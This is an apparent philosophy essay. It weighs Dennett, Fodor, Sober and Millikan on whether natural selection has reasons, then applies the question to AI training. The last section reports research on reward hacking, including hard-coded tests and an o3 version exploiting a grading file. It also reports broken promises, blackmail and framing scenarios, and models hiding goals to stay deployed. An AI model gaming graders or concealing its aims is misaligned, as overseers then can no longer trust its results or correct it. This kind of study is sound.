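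Biologists who talk about Mother Nature don't necessarily make this mistake. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, Birch distinguishes four claims about maximising fitness, some about populations and others about individuals. He notes that the idea has a bad reputation in population genetics but remains popular in other areas of biology. Behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour evolves, usually start by asking what an individual would do to increase its own fitness or inclusive fitness. Their answers can be right even if selection doesn't maximise anything for the population.

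Dennett could say that he always used Mother Nature in this second way. When she chose four eggs for a bird, she chose what was best for the parents, not for the species. If we assume she aims to do the best for each parent, we will predict equal numbers of sons and daughters, as Fisher did. But we would make the same predictions by imagining the parent as the chooser, including the same mistakes in the prisoner's dilemma if both choosers follow the dominance principle. We could therefore drop Mother Nature, keep the parent, and predict just as well.

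An example from physics in Sober's 1996 lecture helps explain why the predictions don't support a chooser. We can accurately predict light's path from air into water by asking which route takes the least time, but nobody thinks that light is trying to save time or benefits from arriving early. Sober thinks the laws of natural selection are similar, because they would be the same whether or not they benefited anyone. The traits that selection produces do depend on benefits. Zebras run fast because running fast was good for the zebras that did it, so it makes some sense to ask what a zebra would want, even though selection itself gains nothing from fast zebras.

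## How definite the reasons found in evolution are

A leopard frog flicks out its tongue at any small dark thing that moves past it. Near a pond these things are mostly flies, so the frog usually gets a meal, but it will also swallow an air-gun pellet. We can see why such a reflex would spread among frogs that live near flies. It is harder to say what the reflex is for, since catching flies, getting food and catching small dark things all seem reasonable answers.

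This matters because Dennett called free-floating rationales reasons, and reasons depend on how we describe things. Suppose a man opens a window to let out smoke, and the wind blows out the candles. If it was the third time he had opened the window that evening, we can also say that the third opening put out the candles, because an act has the same effects however we describe it. But we can't say that he opened the window in order to put out the candles, even though the same act did both. If the frog's reflex has a reason, some descriptions of what it achieves should likewise be right and others wrong. The choice of description also determines whether a frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake, as it did for the animal that swallowed windblown bark.

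### Granny's zinnias

Jerry Fodor thought that natural selection could never settle a question such as whether a frog's reflex is for catching flies or for catching small dark things. *Against Darwinism* (2008) argues that if all the small dark things around a pond are flies, a frog that snaps at small dark things gets just as many meals as one that snaps at flies. The claim that selection favoured the reflex for catching flies implies that snapping would not have helped frogs in ponds where the dark things were mostly pellets, but those ponds never existed. Fodor could think of only two things that might make such a claim true, a mind or a law.

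To show how a mind could select for one trait and not another that comes with it, Fodor imagined a grandmother who breeds zinnias for the market. The zinnias that sell best also have the most elaborate roots. Granny is selecting for price and not for roots, because she has price in mind. If buyers began to prefer zinnias with short roots, she would breed those. Natural selection has no mind, and Fodor thought that inventing a Mother Nature didn't help, since "Nothing cramps one's causal powers like not existing." He asked why nobody also believes in a "Granny Gravity" who likes objects to fall at a certain rate.

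Fodor made the same point against Dennett in an exchange of letters, reprinted in Leiter Reports' *Fodor v. Dennett on Adaptationism* (2007). Dennett had written that spandrels, the spaces left over between arches, can exist only because something selected for the arches. Fodor agreed that this is true of a cathedral, which had an architect, but asked how it could be true where there was no architect.

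A law could also determine which trait was selected for, because laws apply to cases that never arise. A law that large animals outcompete small ones would cover animals that never lived. But Fodor doubted that there are such laws, because whether a trait helps depends so heavily on everything else. Being green helps an animal in green surroundings by hiding it, but not if it also hides the animal from mates. He concluded that biologists can tell the history of how a particular trait spread, but that the theory of natural selection can't explain why organisms have the traits they do.

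This argument is awkward for Dennett because he agreed with Fodor that we can't make sense of "selected for" without the language of minds. Dennett concluded that we should treat selection as a chooser, while Fodor wanted to give up "selected for" because there is no chooser.

In *On Fodor on Darwinian Evolution*, an exchange between Fodor and the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, Harnad objects to the contrast between breeders and natural selection. He regards breeding as a special case of natural selection, in which human tastes affect which dogs reproduce just as predators' tastes might. This describes what happens to the dogs fairly, but Fodor could reply that Granny's taste is still a taste for one thing and not another, while the weather has no tastes.

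### What Sober grants and what he denies

In his replies of 2008 and 2010, Sober accepts much of this. He agrees that selection is mindless and that claims about why it favoured a trait imply something about what would have happened otherwise. He also grants that if two traits always go together in a population, one becomes more common exactly when the other does. We therefore can't tell from the change in numbers which of them mattered.

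But Sober thinks selection involves more than the change in numbers. On his causal account, there is selection for a trait when the trait itself helps its bearers survive and reproduce. In a magazine exchange about their book *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini accepted that there is a fact about which of two linked traits does this, and that scientists can find it by changing one trait at a time. They denied only that natural selection could distinguish the traits, and they asked what mechanism connects a trait's causing better reproduction to there being selection for it. Sober answers that no mechanism is needed, because "this trait caused better reproduction" and "there was selection for this trait" state the same fact.

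If he is right, we don't need a mind to explain why one description is correct and another isn't. Claims about which property made the difference are just as sensitive to description, as the whisky and ice examples showed, and Sober thinks this is why claims about "selection for" are too. Reasons and causes therefore differ less in this respect than they first seemed to.

Sober also thinks Fodor gave up on laws too quickly. The gravitational force on the earth depends on the sun, the moon and everything else with mass, but this only means that the law of gravity has many variables to fill in. Fisher's sex-ratio model also has variables, such as the resources needed to raise a son, and it applies to any population that meets its conditions. Fodor had compared being selected for to getting rich. People get rich by inheritance, robbery or luck, so there can hardly be a theory of getting rich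 as such. Sober agrees that the causes of selection have little in common, but says the same is true of forces in physics. Physics has separate laws for gravity and electricity, and general laws for how things move once forces act on them. Similarly, biologists have separate models of what creates selection for sex ratios or for altruism, and general models of how selection changes a population.

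It isn't clear that a law is necessary anyway. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini said that Napoleon lost at Waterloo because rain had made the ground too muddy for a cavalry charge, without assuming there are laws about mud. Sober asks why claims about selection should meet a higher standard. Fodor had even allowed that what the ball-sorting toy sorts for is settled by how it works and not by a law, and a frog's eyes, tongue and stomach also work in a particular way.

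Fodor later told Sober that the book had never denied that selection could favour one of two linked traits, and had denied only that there could be a theory about it. If so, his argument does little to weaken Dennett's case for free-floating rationales, which requires particular traits to have reasons but doesn't require a single theory that covers them all.

### Two causes in one chain

Sober's method easily separates the heart's pumping from its sound, but it is harder to apply to the frog, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains. The frog gets food by responding to small dark things. If the flies turned white, the frog would ignore them and starve. It would also starve if they stayed dark but stopped being nutritious. Being dark and being nutritious both pass the test because they contribute at different points in the same process,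 while the heart's sound contributes nothing.

The philosopher Karen Neander concluded that the frog's eye represents something small, dark and moving. No frog's eye has ever been able to detect nutritional value, and selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that no frog had. Her conclusion also suits scientists who study frog vision, since they want to know what the eye responds to. On Neander's view, a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet has seen it correctly. Frogs can still misrepresent things. For example, some with brain damage try to catch an experimenter's hand or their own legs.

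Millikan looks instead at what has to be true for the tongue to do its job. She argues that a flick of the tongue helps produce the next generation of frogs because the thing it catches is a fly, or because it is nutritious, and that the fly's darkness plays no part.

In *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, Bergman (2021) describes how both approaches can lead to strange results. Teleosemanticists hold that what a mental state means depends on what selection favoured. If we follow Neander back along the chain of causes, we reach the pattern of light on the frog's retina, and it seems odd to say that the frog is looking for that. Following Millikan forwards adds more and more conditions for success. Neander's example is a male hoverfly chasing a female. His ancestors reproduced only when the female was fertile and lived long enough to lay eggs, so Millikan's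 approach seems to imply that he is mistaken if he chases a female that a bat is about to eat.

Bergman suggests that we stop looking for a single answer and say that the frog's state has several contents, each useful for explaining something different. Some contents are still ruled out, because nobody thinks that the reflex is for catching pellets or helicopters. He compares this to the word "bald", which has no exact boundary but clearly doesn't apply to a man with a full head of hair. By contrast, Artiga (2020), in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, counts it against a theory if it gives several contents where science and common sense would give one. But common sense doesn't obviously give one for the frog, and different sciences may need different ones. *Darwin and Disjunction* argues that a state solves a problem of selection only under particular descriptions, and that foraging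 theory couldn't generalise without them. A theory of how animals should search for food has to describe what they're looking for as food, rather than as small dark things.

### Dennett on the lack of a further fact

In 1990 Dennett wrote that we have to give up the idea that there must be "one, determinate, right answer" to the question of what something is for. He added that if no deeper fact settles what a thing is for, none settles what a thought means either.

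Dennett's best argument for this concerns people. Suppose someone says "Now I press button A" while pressing button B. This could be a slip of the tongue or a slip of the finger, and usually the person knows which. But perhaps they were under pressure, had good reasons to press either button, and can't say which it was. Dennett points out that even a record of their intentions in the brain would need interpreting, and that we might find both intentions there. If there is sometimes no answer even for a person, who can speak, we shouldn't insist that there is one for a frog.

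Dennett also quoted the philosopher Alexander Rosenberg on a similar argument in biology. Selection acts on an organ only as part of a whole organism. We could therefore assign the organ a different purpose, adjust the purposes we assign to other organs, and still explain how well the organism does. If this were always possible, the uncertainty about the frog's tongue would also apply to its other organs.

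The case of the buttons is unusual, however, because we can usually tell what people are after by seeing what they do in other situations. An ordinary frog does much less that could help us tell what it is after. Bergman illustrates the point with a frog that can learn. After swallowing a few hard pellets, it stops snapping at dark things that follow the pop of an air gun. If its inner state meant only that something small and dark was passing, we would have to say that the frog got worse at noticing such things just as it got better at feeding itself. It makes more sense to say that it was after food all along. The argument isn't conclusive, since learning might have changed what the state means.

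Human beliefs come from many kinds of evidence and affect many kinds of action, so Bergman expects them to be much more definite than any state of a frog. Dennett can accept this and still say people and frogs differ only in degree, but then the frog is a poor guide to how indefinite our own beliefs are. Dennett had described Bennett as thinking that beliefs can always be specified precisely, but Bennett replied that he too accepted some indeterminacy.

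### Millikan on keeping the vagueness local

Dennett and Millikan agree that the frog's reflex has no perfectly exact purpose, but they disagree about why. Dennett thinks that we discover what things are for by interpreting them as the work of a rational agent, so he puts the intentional stance first. He also often appealed to Quine's argument that interpretation is never fully settled. That argument rests on the view that what one belief means depends on what the person's other beliefs mean, so we could reinterpret them all together and fit the person's behaviour equally well.

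Millikan puts the design stance first. Because someone designed a smoke alarm to go off when there is smoke, we can expect it to do so without treating it as rational. Her map of Stockholm was meant to show that even our expectations about rational animals depend on design. Without a history of selection, saying that an animal will act sensibly because all its actions are sensible may be true, but it doesn't explain anything. It is like saying that Johnny was born on a weekday because every boy in the room was.

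If design comes first, Quine's argument doesn't apply to what selection favoured, because nature has only a history of which traits helped which animals, with no network of beliefs that we could reinterpret all at once. We may know very little of that history, but, as Millikan says, "Indeterminate evidence for history is not indeterminate history." There may be an answer to what the plates on a stegosaurus's back were for, even if biologists never find it.

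Millikan allows for some real vagueness. Selection may push a trait one way in an ice age and another way when the climate warms, leaving a compromise. A peacock's tail is a compromise between flying and attracting a mate. In the frog's case, it is unclear how abstractly to describe the cause of its success. We could say that a fly was there, or nutrition, or certain protein molecules, and Millikan sees no principled way to choose. But she insists that such problems don't spread to other cases. Doubts about whether to say "nutrition" or "protein" give us no reason to doubt that the frog's heart is for pumping blood. This seems a good answer to the argument Dennett took from Rosenberg, because we can investigate what the heart contributes without first deciding how to describe the frog's food.

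### A pond with pellets

To compare the three views, imagine that 100 small dark things pass each frog every day. A snap uses one unit of energy. A fly supplies five units and a pellet none. Some frogs snap at everything small and dark, and others have sharper eyes and snap only at flies. The table gives the energy each kind of frog gains in a day.

| What passes the frog | Snaps at every dark thing | Snaps only at flies |
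|---|---|---|
| 100 flies | 400 | 400 |
| 50 flies and 50 pellets | 150 | 200 |
| 100 pellets | −100 | 0 |

When only flies are around, the two kinds do equally well, so Fodor is right that selection can't favour either. If all the frogs have the less discriminating eyes, we shouldn't look for a reason why these were better than sharper ones. Perhaps sharper eyes never arose, or the less discriminating ones spread by luck.

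But we can still explain why frogs snap at all. Because flies contain energy, either kind of frog gains 400 units, while a frog that never snapped would gain nothing. If flies were still dark but had no energy, as in the last row, snapping would be a waste. That was already true when there were no pellets, and it didn't take a mind or a law about which traits win to make it true, so Fodor's argument fails here.

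We can test "fly" against "food" in the same way. Suppose equally nutritious small dark beetles replace 50 of the 100 flies. A frog that snaps at everything still gains 400 units, and one that takes only flies gains 200. Flies mattered to the frogs because they were food, so "food" better describes what snapping achieved. But the frogs also had to respond to the right things to get it. The claims that the eye was selected for responding to small dark things and that the reflex was selected for getting food can both be right, because they describe different steps.

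We can call the less discriminating frog a food-catcher that is often wrong or a catcher of dark things that is always right, and the two descriptions lead us to expect different things about evolution. If the reflex is for getting food, we should expect frogs with sharper eyes to do better once pellets appear, and the middle row shows that they do. If it were for catching dark things, sharper eyes would look like a defect. Dennett might say that the choice of description makes no difference, because the frog will snap at the pellets either way. But he judges descriptions by whether they help us predict, and by that standard he has a reason to prefer "food".

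Dennett gave a harder case in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). Keepers move some frogs to a zoo without flies and launch pellets of food past them. The frogs thrive and eventually have descendants that have never seen a fly. Dennett asked what the signal from the frogs' eyes to their brains now means, and doubted that there was an exact moment when its meaning changed from flies to pellets. Millikan regards such transitions as brief and not very interesting, since a trait in transition usually serves both functions. In this case there may not have been a transition at all. If the frogs' reflex was for getting food, it still is in the zoo, and the puzzle arises only because "fly" was too specific a description of what the signal meant.

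Millikan's position is therefore the strongest on the frog. The possible purposes fall within narrow limits, and Sober's method lets her narrow them further by asking what would have happened if two properties had not occurred together. The method fails only when we can't change one property without changing the other, as in Fodor's example of being triangular and being trilateral. Every figure with three straight sides has three angles, so no experiment could show that selection favoured an animal for recognising the sides and not the angles. A person can think about one without thinking about the other, so selection for recognising such shapes can't be the whole explanation of what human thoughts are about. But the frog's reflex doesn't require such a fine distinction, and biologists have no reason to make one.

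### How much a rationale can say

We can therefore use a free-floating rationale to state which effect of a trait helped the animals that had it and how the trait produced that effect, though we can be wrong about either. We can't use it to claim that selection favoured a trait over an alternative that never existed or one that did equally well. We also shouldn't treat the choice between two descriptions as meaningful if no possible difference in the animals' lives could have made one true and the other false.

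This affects how Dennett presents rationales. In the soliloquy he wrote for the bird that feigns a broken wing, the bird reasons about what the predator believes. The display would have worked equally well on a fox that believed the bird was injured and on a fox that simply chased anything flapping along the ground. If both kinds of fox behaved alike whenever they met the birds' ancestors, selection among the birds gives us no reason to prefer a soliloquy about what the fox believes to one about what it chases. We would have to study foxes to find out what a fox believes. From the rationale we can conclude only that the display drew foxes away from the nest because of how they respond to a bird that looks easy to catch.

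## What follows for attributing goals to the training of AI systems

We can't learn what an AI model wants only from what its training rewarded, just as we can't learn what a fox believes only by studying the birds that fool it. People who build these models often say that training "wants" the model to pass its tests, much as Dennett said that Mother Nature chose four eggs for a bird. Saying that training "wants" something is convenient, but it can mean several different things.

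Training repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, in ways that reduce error or increase reward. In pre-training, a language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing. Developers then often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and the adjustments make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

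### A model that hard-codes its answers

Suppose some developers want a model to write working programs. They can't read every program, so they reward the model according to the fraction of tests its program passes. Genuine solutions earn 0.8 on average, because some have bugs. The model can also hard-code the answers by writing a program that recognises each test and returns the expected result. Such a program always earns 1 but is useless for anything else. At present the model hard-codes the answers 10 per cent of the time.

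The developers may want working programs, an aim they tried to capture by rewarding passed tests. But training also reinforces hard-coding, which earns reward because the tests check only a few known cases. The trained model may have a goal of its own, which can differ from both the developers' aim and the behaviour that training reinforces.

Only the reason hard-coding earns reward can be a free-floating rationale, because hard-coding would earn reward even if neither the developers nor the model had ever thought of the flaw in the tests. The developers had their own aim in mind when they wrote the reward rule, and any goal the model has belongs to the model.

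Suppose a model is trained with the simplest kind of reinforcement learning and has only one adjustable number, the log-odds of hard-coding. This is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that the model hard-codes to the chance that it doesn't. Each attempt raises the number if the model hard-coded and lowers it if it didn't, in proportion to the reward. The change per unit of reward is larger for the rarer behaviour.

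| What the model does | How often | Reward | Push per unit of reward | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-codes | 0.1 | 1 | +0.9 | +0.090 |
| Solves honestly | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.072 |

The sum, 0.018, is the gradient. We get the same result by multiplying the two probabilities by the difference in reward, 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2. If the developers raise the log-odds by this amount, the chance of hard-coding rises from 10 to about 10.16 per cent. After enough such steps, the model will hard-code nearly every time.

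Nothing in this calculation represents cheating, since the numbers would be identical if the option that earned 1 had been a better honest method. But we can use the rationale to predict what would happen if the tests changed. If the developers add secret tests, so that hard-coding earns only 0.3, the gradient becomes 0.1 × 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.045, and hard-coding becomes rarer. In Sober's terms, there was selection for passing the tests the grader ran, and we can establish this without supposing that training wanted anything.

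### From what training selects to what the model wants

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, try to predict a model's motivations from what training selects. They start from "cognitive patterns", computations inside the model that influence its behaviour. Training selects a pattern when its effects on behaviour cause the pattern to gain influence. They define a motivation as a pattern that favours whatever actions it expects to bring about some result.

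Mallen and Shlegeris say that describing a model as having motivations only helps us predict it and doesn't imply any particular mechanism, which is close to Dennett's view of belief and desire. They also admit that their definition fits every possible behaviour, since we can always say that a model wants to do exactly what it does in each situation. The same problem arises with Dennett's lectern, which we can describe as wanting to stay where it is.

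Still, the method can save a lot of work, which Sober's imagined agents rarely did. Suppose a capable model wants as many paperclips as possible to exist in the distant future. If it knows that developers keep and use only models that score well, it will try to score well. We can therefore predict that training will favour it without working out what it would do in any particular task. The imagined agent here is a product of training, so this is type 1 agential thinking and doesn't require training itself to have a goal.

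The method also doesn't distinguish between several possible motives. A model might hard-code because it wants reward, or because it wants paperclips and has to earn reward to stay in use. It might instead have several narrower motives, such as passing tests in programming tasks. Mallen and Shlegeris add that training might leave a model's good intentions intact and teach it that the developers want hard-coded answers. Such a model should stop once the developers convince it that they don't, whereas a model that wants reward has no reason to stop while hard-coding still earns it. As long as these models hard-code equally often and earn the same rewards, the gradient is 0.018 for all of them.

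To choose between these possibilities, Mallen and Shlegeris consider what else shapes a model, such as which motives take the fewest parameters to encode and what remains from pre-training. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that their approach leaves out how a model's motives might change when it reflects on them.

Some philosophers use a model's training history to ask what its internal states are for. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats training as a form of artificial selection, in which parameters that reduce error are more likely to survive and so acquire functions. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) likewise draws on training for a standard by which a model's states succeed or fail. The comparison with selection fits reinforcement learning better than pre-training,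 because in reinforcement learning a model's attempts vary and the successful kinds become more common. The gradient in pre-training is computed directly from the text, without the model having to try out variants.

Functions can also change. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) gives the example of Play-Doh, which was a wallpaper cleaner before it was a toy. Even if a model's first function was to predict text, later training may have given it others, so it is too simple to say that a language model only "wants" to predict the next word.

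*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises a more basic difficulty. Theories such as Millikan's explain what a state represents in a system that already uses its states to guide behaviour, but they were not designed to explain how a system comes to represent anything. So the history of training may explain why a model contains a circuit for looking up test answers, but it doesn't show that the model represents passing the tests as a goal. We need to study the model itself to find out whether it does.

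### The same hack, with and without permission

Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the grader. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learn to reward hack can start to misbehave in quite different situations. They also found that telling the model in its training prompt that hacking is acceptable prevents this wider misbehaviour, a method called inoculation prompting.

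Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, replicated both results with Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download. They took 103 programming problems and made the tests wrong so that an honest solution would fail. A program could pass by hard-coding the expected answers or by shutting itself down before the tests ran, and the prompt hinted at both tricks. In some runs, the prompt also included permission to use them, such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". As a control, they trained other models on a version of the tasks in which the tricks didn't work.

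The researchers then tested the models in situations that had little to do with programming. In one, a model working as a trading assistant could get its role expanded by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. In another, a model could use blackmail to stop its company from adopting a system that would detect misaligned models. Jose and Stastny averaged the results of these two tests with eight ratings from an automated audit. Higher scores meant worse behaviour.

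Models that learned to hack without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36 in the five runs, and their scores began to rise at about the time they started hacking. Models that learned to hack with permission scored about the same as models that never learned to hack. But the effect was small. When the researchers left out the blackmail test, hacking without permission raised the average score only from 0.265 to 0.298.

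Both groups of models hacked the same tests, and their grades didn't depend on whether the prompt had given permission. Hacking was therefore rewarded for the same reason in both groups, but the models differed in what else they learned. Someone who knew only that training "wanted" the models to pass the tests couldn't have predicted which group would behave worse afterwards.

One could object that the permission merely taught the models to hack when they see a certain sentence. Something similar happened in *Countdown-Code* (2026), where two smaller models hacked almost every time while a sentence in the prompt pointed to the loophole, and almost never once the researchers removed it. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work that attributes part of the benefit to training with any fixed prompt. But the prompt's content seems to matter too. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), which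 trained models on examples of hacking, found that instructions unrelated to hacking worked much worse than instructions that encouraged it.

Other researchers have had mixed results. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, found no measurable benefit from giving permission, though most of their models misbehaved so rarely that a benefit would have been hard to detect. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two other models that learned to hack and became more reward-seeking without becoming egregiously misaligned. Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its own models, but according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* it gives only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

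Jose and Stastny also tried to give permission before the reinforcement learning, by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in a grader. The model then spoke well of hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to hack, its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than every run without the documents (p = 0.008). The documents had already made the model much worse on the blackmail test before any reinforcement learning, but the result held when the researchers left that test out.

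The researchers suspect that the model already associated hacking with bad behaviour from pre-training, and that the documents strengthened this association instead of breaking it. Documents that created a new association worked as intended. When these linked hacking to judging actions by their consequences, models that learned to hack also began to reason about ethics that way. These results come from one model and one set of tasks, but they suggest that what a model learns from a reward depends on the associations it already has.

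Natural selection has no equivalent of pre-training on human writing, which Carlsmith's essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* counts as a notable difference from AI training. A model has to understand concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early, which makes its later motives more likely to involve them. It may understand a concept without caring about it, but this early understanding is another reason not to infer a model's goals from its rewards alone.

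### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that wants to please its developers and a model that wants a high score will behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguished the two by changing what the models believed. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, while the other's stated the reverse. Both copies then had to choose between finishing a programming task and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

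The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. A late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. So as training went on, the model seems to have become more responsive to what the grader supposedly rewarded.

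The same kind of evidence justified attributing beliefs to the two drivers, who behaved differently because only one knew the bridge was closed. If we suppose the late version wants the grader's approval, we can predict how a change in its beliefs will change its behaviour. We cannot do this with natural selection, because it has no beliefs to change.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure objectively whether an AI system pursues goals. Dennett would have agreed that attributing a goal involves interpretation, but he thought an interpretation could capture a real pattern if it helped us win bets. Someone who read the documents and then bet on the late version's behaviour would have done well.

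A more practical worry is that invented documents may not change a model's beliefs very deeply, as Jose and Stastny found. Højmark and colleagues partly avoid this problem by measuring what the models did rather than what they said. They also checked the method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

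Some of the o3 versions also reasoned explicitly about the grader. One found a grading file, saw that it checked for a particular pattern, and added that pattern to its program, though it was irrelevant to the task. When a model works out why a behaviour is rewarded, the reason is no longer free-floating. But a model doesn't have to do this to score well. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that a model can reliably earn reward without having any concept of reward. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues warned of the opposite case, a model that understands its training and behaves well so that it can pursue some other goal later. We can't tell from the reward alone which kind of model training has produced.

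### Where training differs from natural selection

Dennett thought machine learning resembled evolution. In Living on Earth's *Minds, Machines and Evolution* (2017), he said that people were learning to "harness evolutionary and quasi-evolutionary processes", and that the resulting machines gave answers we could mostly trust but not fully explain. If he was right about the resemblance, we should expect training to produce free-floating rationales too. But he didn't think the products were agents yet. In Shevlin's *Interview with Daniel Dennett*, he said in 2019 that deep-learning systems were "just fabrics with capacity", from which people might one day make agents. He was discussing systems such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. The late version of o3 fits his idea of an intentional system much better, since we can predict its behaviour from its beliefs about the grader.

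Whether to treat the training process itself as an agent is a separate question. Training differs from natural selection in ways that make it more accurate to describe as an agent, but some of the same differences make that description less necessary.

Unlike natural selection, training has a written objective, and the grader that applies it can make mistakes. A grader that gives full marks to a program that hard-codes its answers is like the thermostat with a lamp next to it. The grader's score is supposed to reflect whether the program works, and the next adjustment to the model depends on that score even when it is wrong. We could therefore say that training "thinks" the program works and correctly predict that it will reinforce hard-coding. Von Bülow could find no such use for Mother Nature's beliefs. But the mistake is the grader's, and we can make the same prediction by saying that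 the grader gave the program full marks.

A written objective also has authors. Fodor's Granny bred zinnias with a price in mind, and the developers have working programs in mind. If "training wants working programs" is true, that is because the developers want them, so we may as well attribute the goal to the developers. Saying instead that "training wants passed tests" describes the reward rule.

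Training also usually adjusts one model by gradients, while natural selection acts on a population whose members compete. In the forest, each tall tree shaded its neighbours, so average fitness fell as tallness spread. A single model working on fixed tasks has no competitors whose reward it could lower. In the hard-coding example, its average reward rises from 0.82 when it hard-codes a tenth of the time to 0.9 when it does so half the time and 1 when it always does. A small enough step along the gradient always raises this average. Training a single model also involves no conflict like the one between the snails and their parasites, which made it unclear whose side Mother Nature was on. Someone who imagines training as an agent that wants more reward will therefore usually be right about the direction of change, though if several models compete, their average reward can fall as fitness did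 in the forest.

Imagining training as an agent that wants reward gives the wrong prediction of how fast a model will take up hard-coding. A person who wanted reward and knew about hard-coding would switch to it at once. In training, the gradient towards hard-coding depends on how often the model already does it. The gradient is 0.018 when the model hard-codes one time in ten, but only about 0.0002 when it does so one time in a thousand, and a model that never tries hard-coding gets no reward for it. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models have probably finished training without learning hacks that would have earned reward, because they never tried them. Training is like Dennett's dull engineer in this way, since both can use a good solution only if one turns up.

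Developers, however, can look ahead. They can accept a worse model for a while, rewrite the tests or start again. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that developers could openly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that pursues reward would do it, and the developers, having discovered this, could train it differently or decide not to release it. The development of a model as a whole therefore involves foresight and real aims, which Mother Nature lacks. But these belong to the developers, so again we can name the people instead of treating the process as an agent.

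The developers' intervention can also favour models that hide their goals. A model that wanted to stay in use for its own purposes would turn down the harmful offer, and the developers might keep it.

Paul Christiano, who pioneered training models from human feedback, expressed a related worry at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he thinks there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, because training rewards models for high scores and not for helping people. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports him saying that models can become aware that they are being tested and already adjust to what they think the evaluator is looking for. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he thinks better graders and fixes for reward hacks should help for the next few generations of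 models, but he doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

Christiano worries about what trained models want, and we can state that worry without saying that training wants anything. Attributing wants to training could even make the problem harder to see. Dennett asked Godfrey-Smith for examples of agential thinking leading people astray. Developers would provide one if they reasoned that because training wanted honesty and the model passed its honesty tests, the model must want to be honest. The late version of o3 kept its promise 91 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. Developers who had seen only that result would not have known how often the model would break its promise once it believed the grader rewarded something else.
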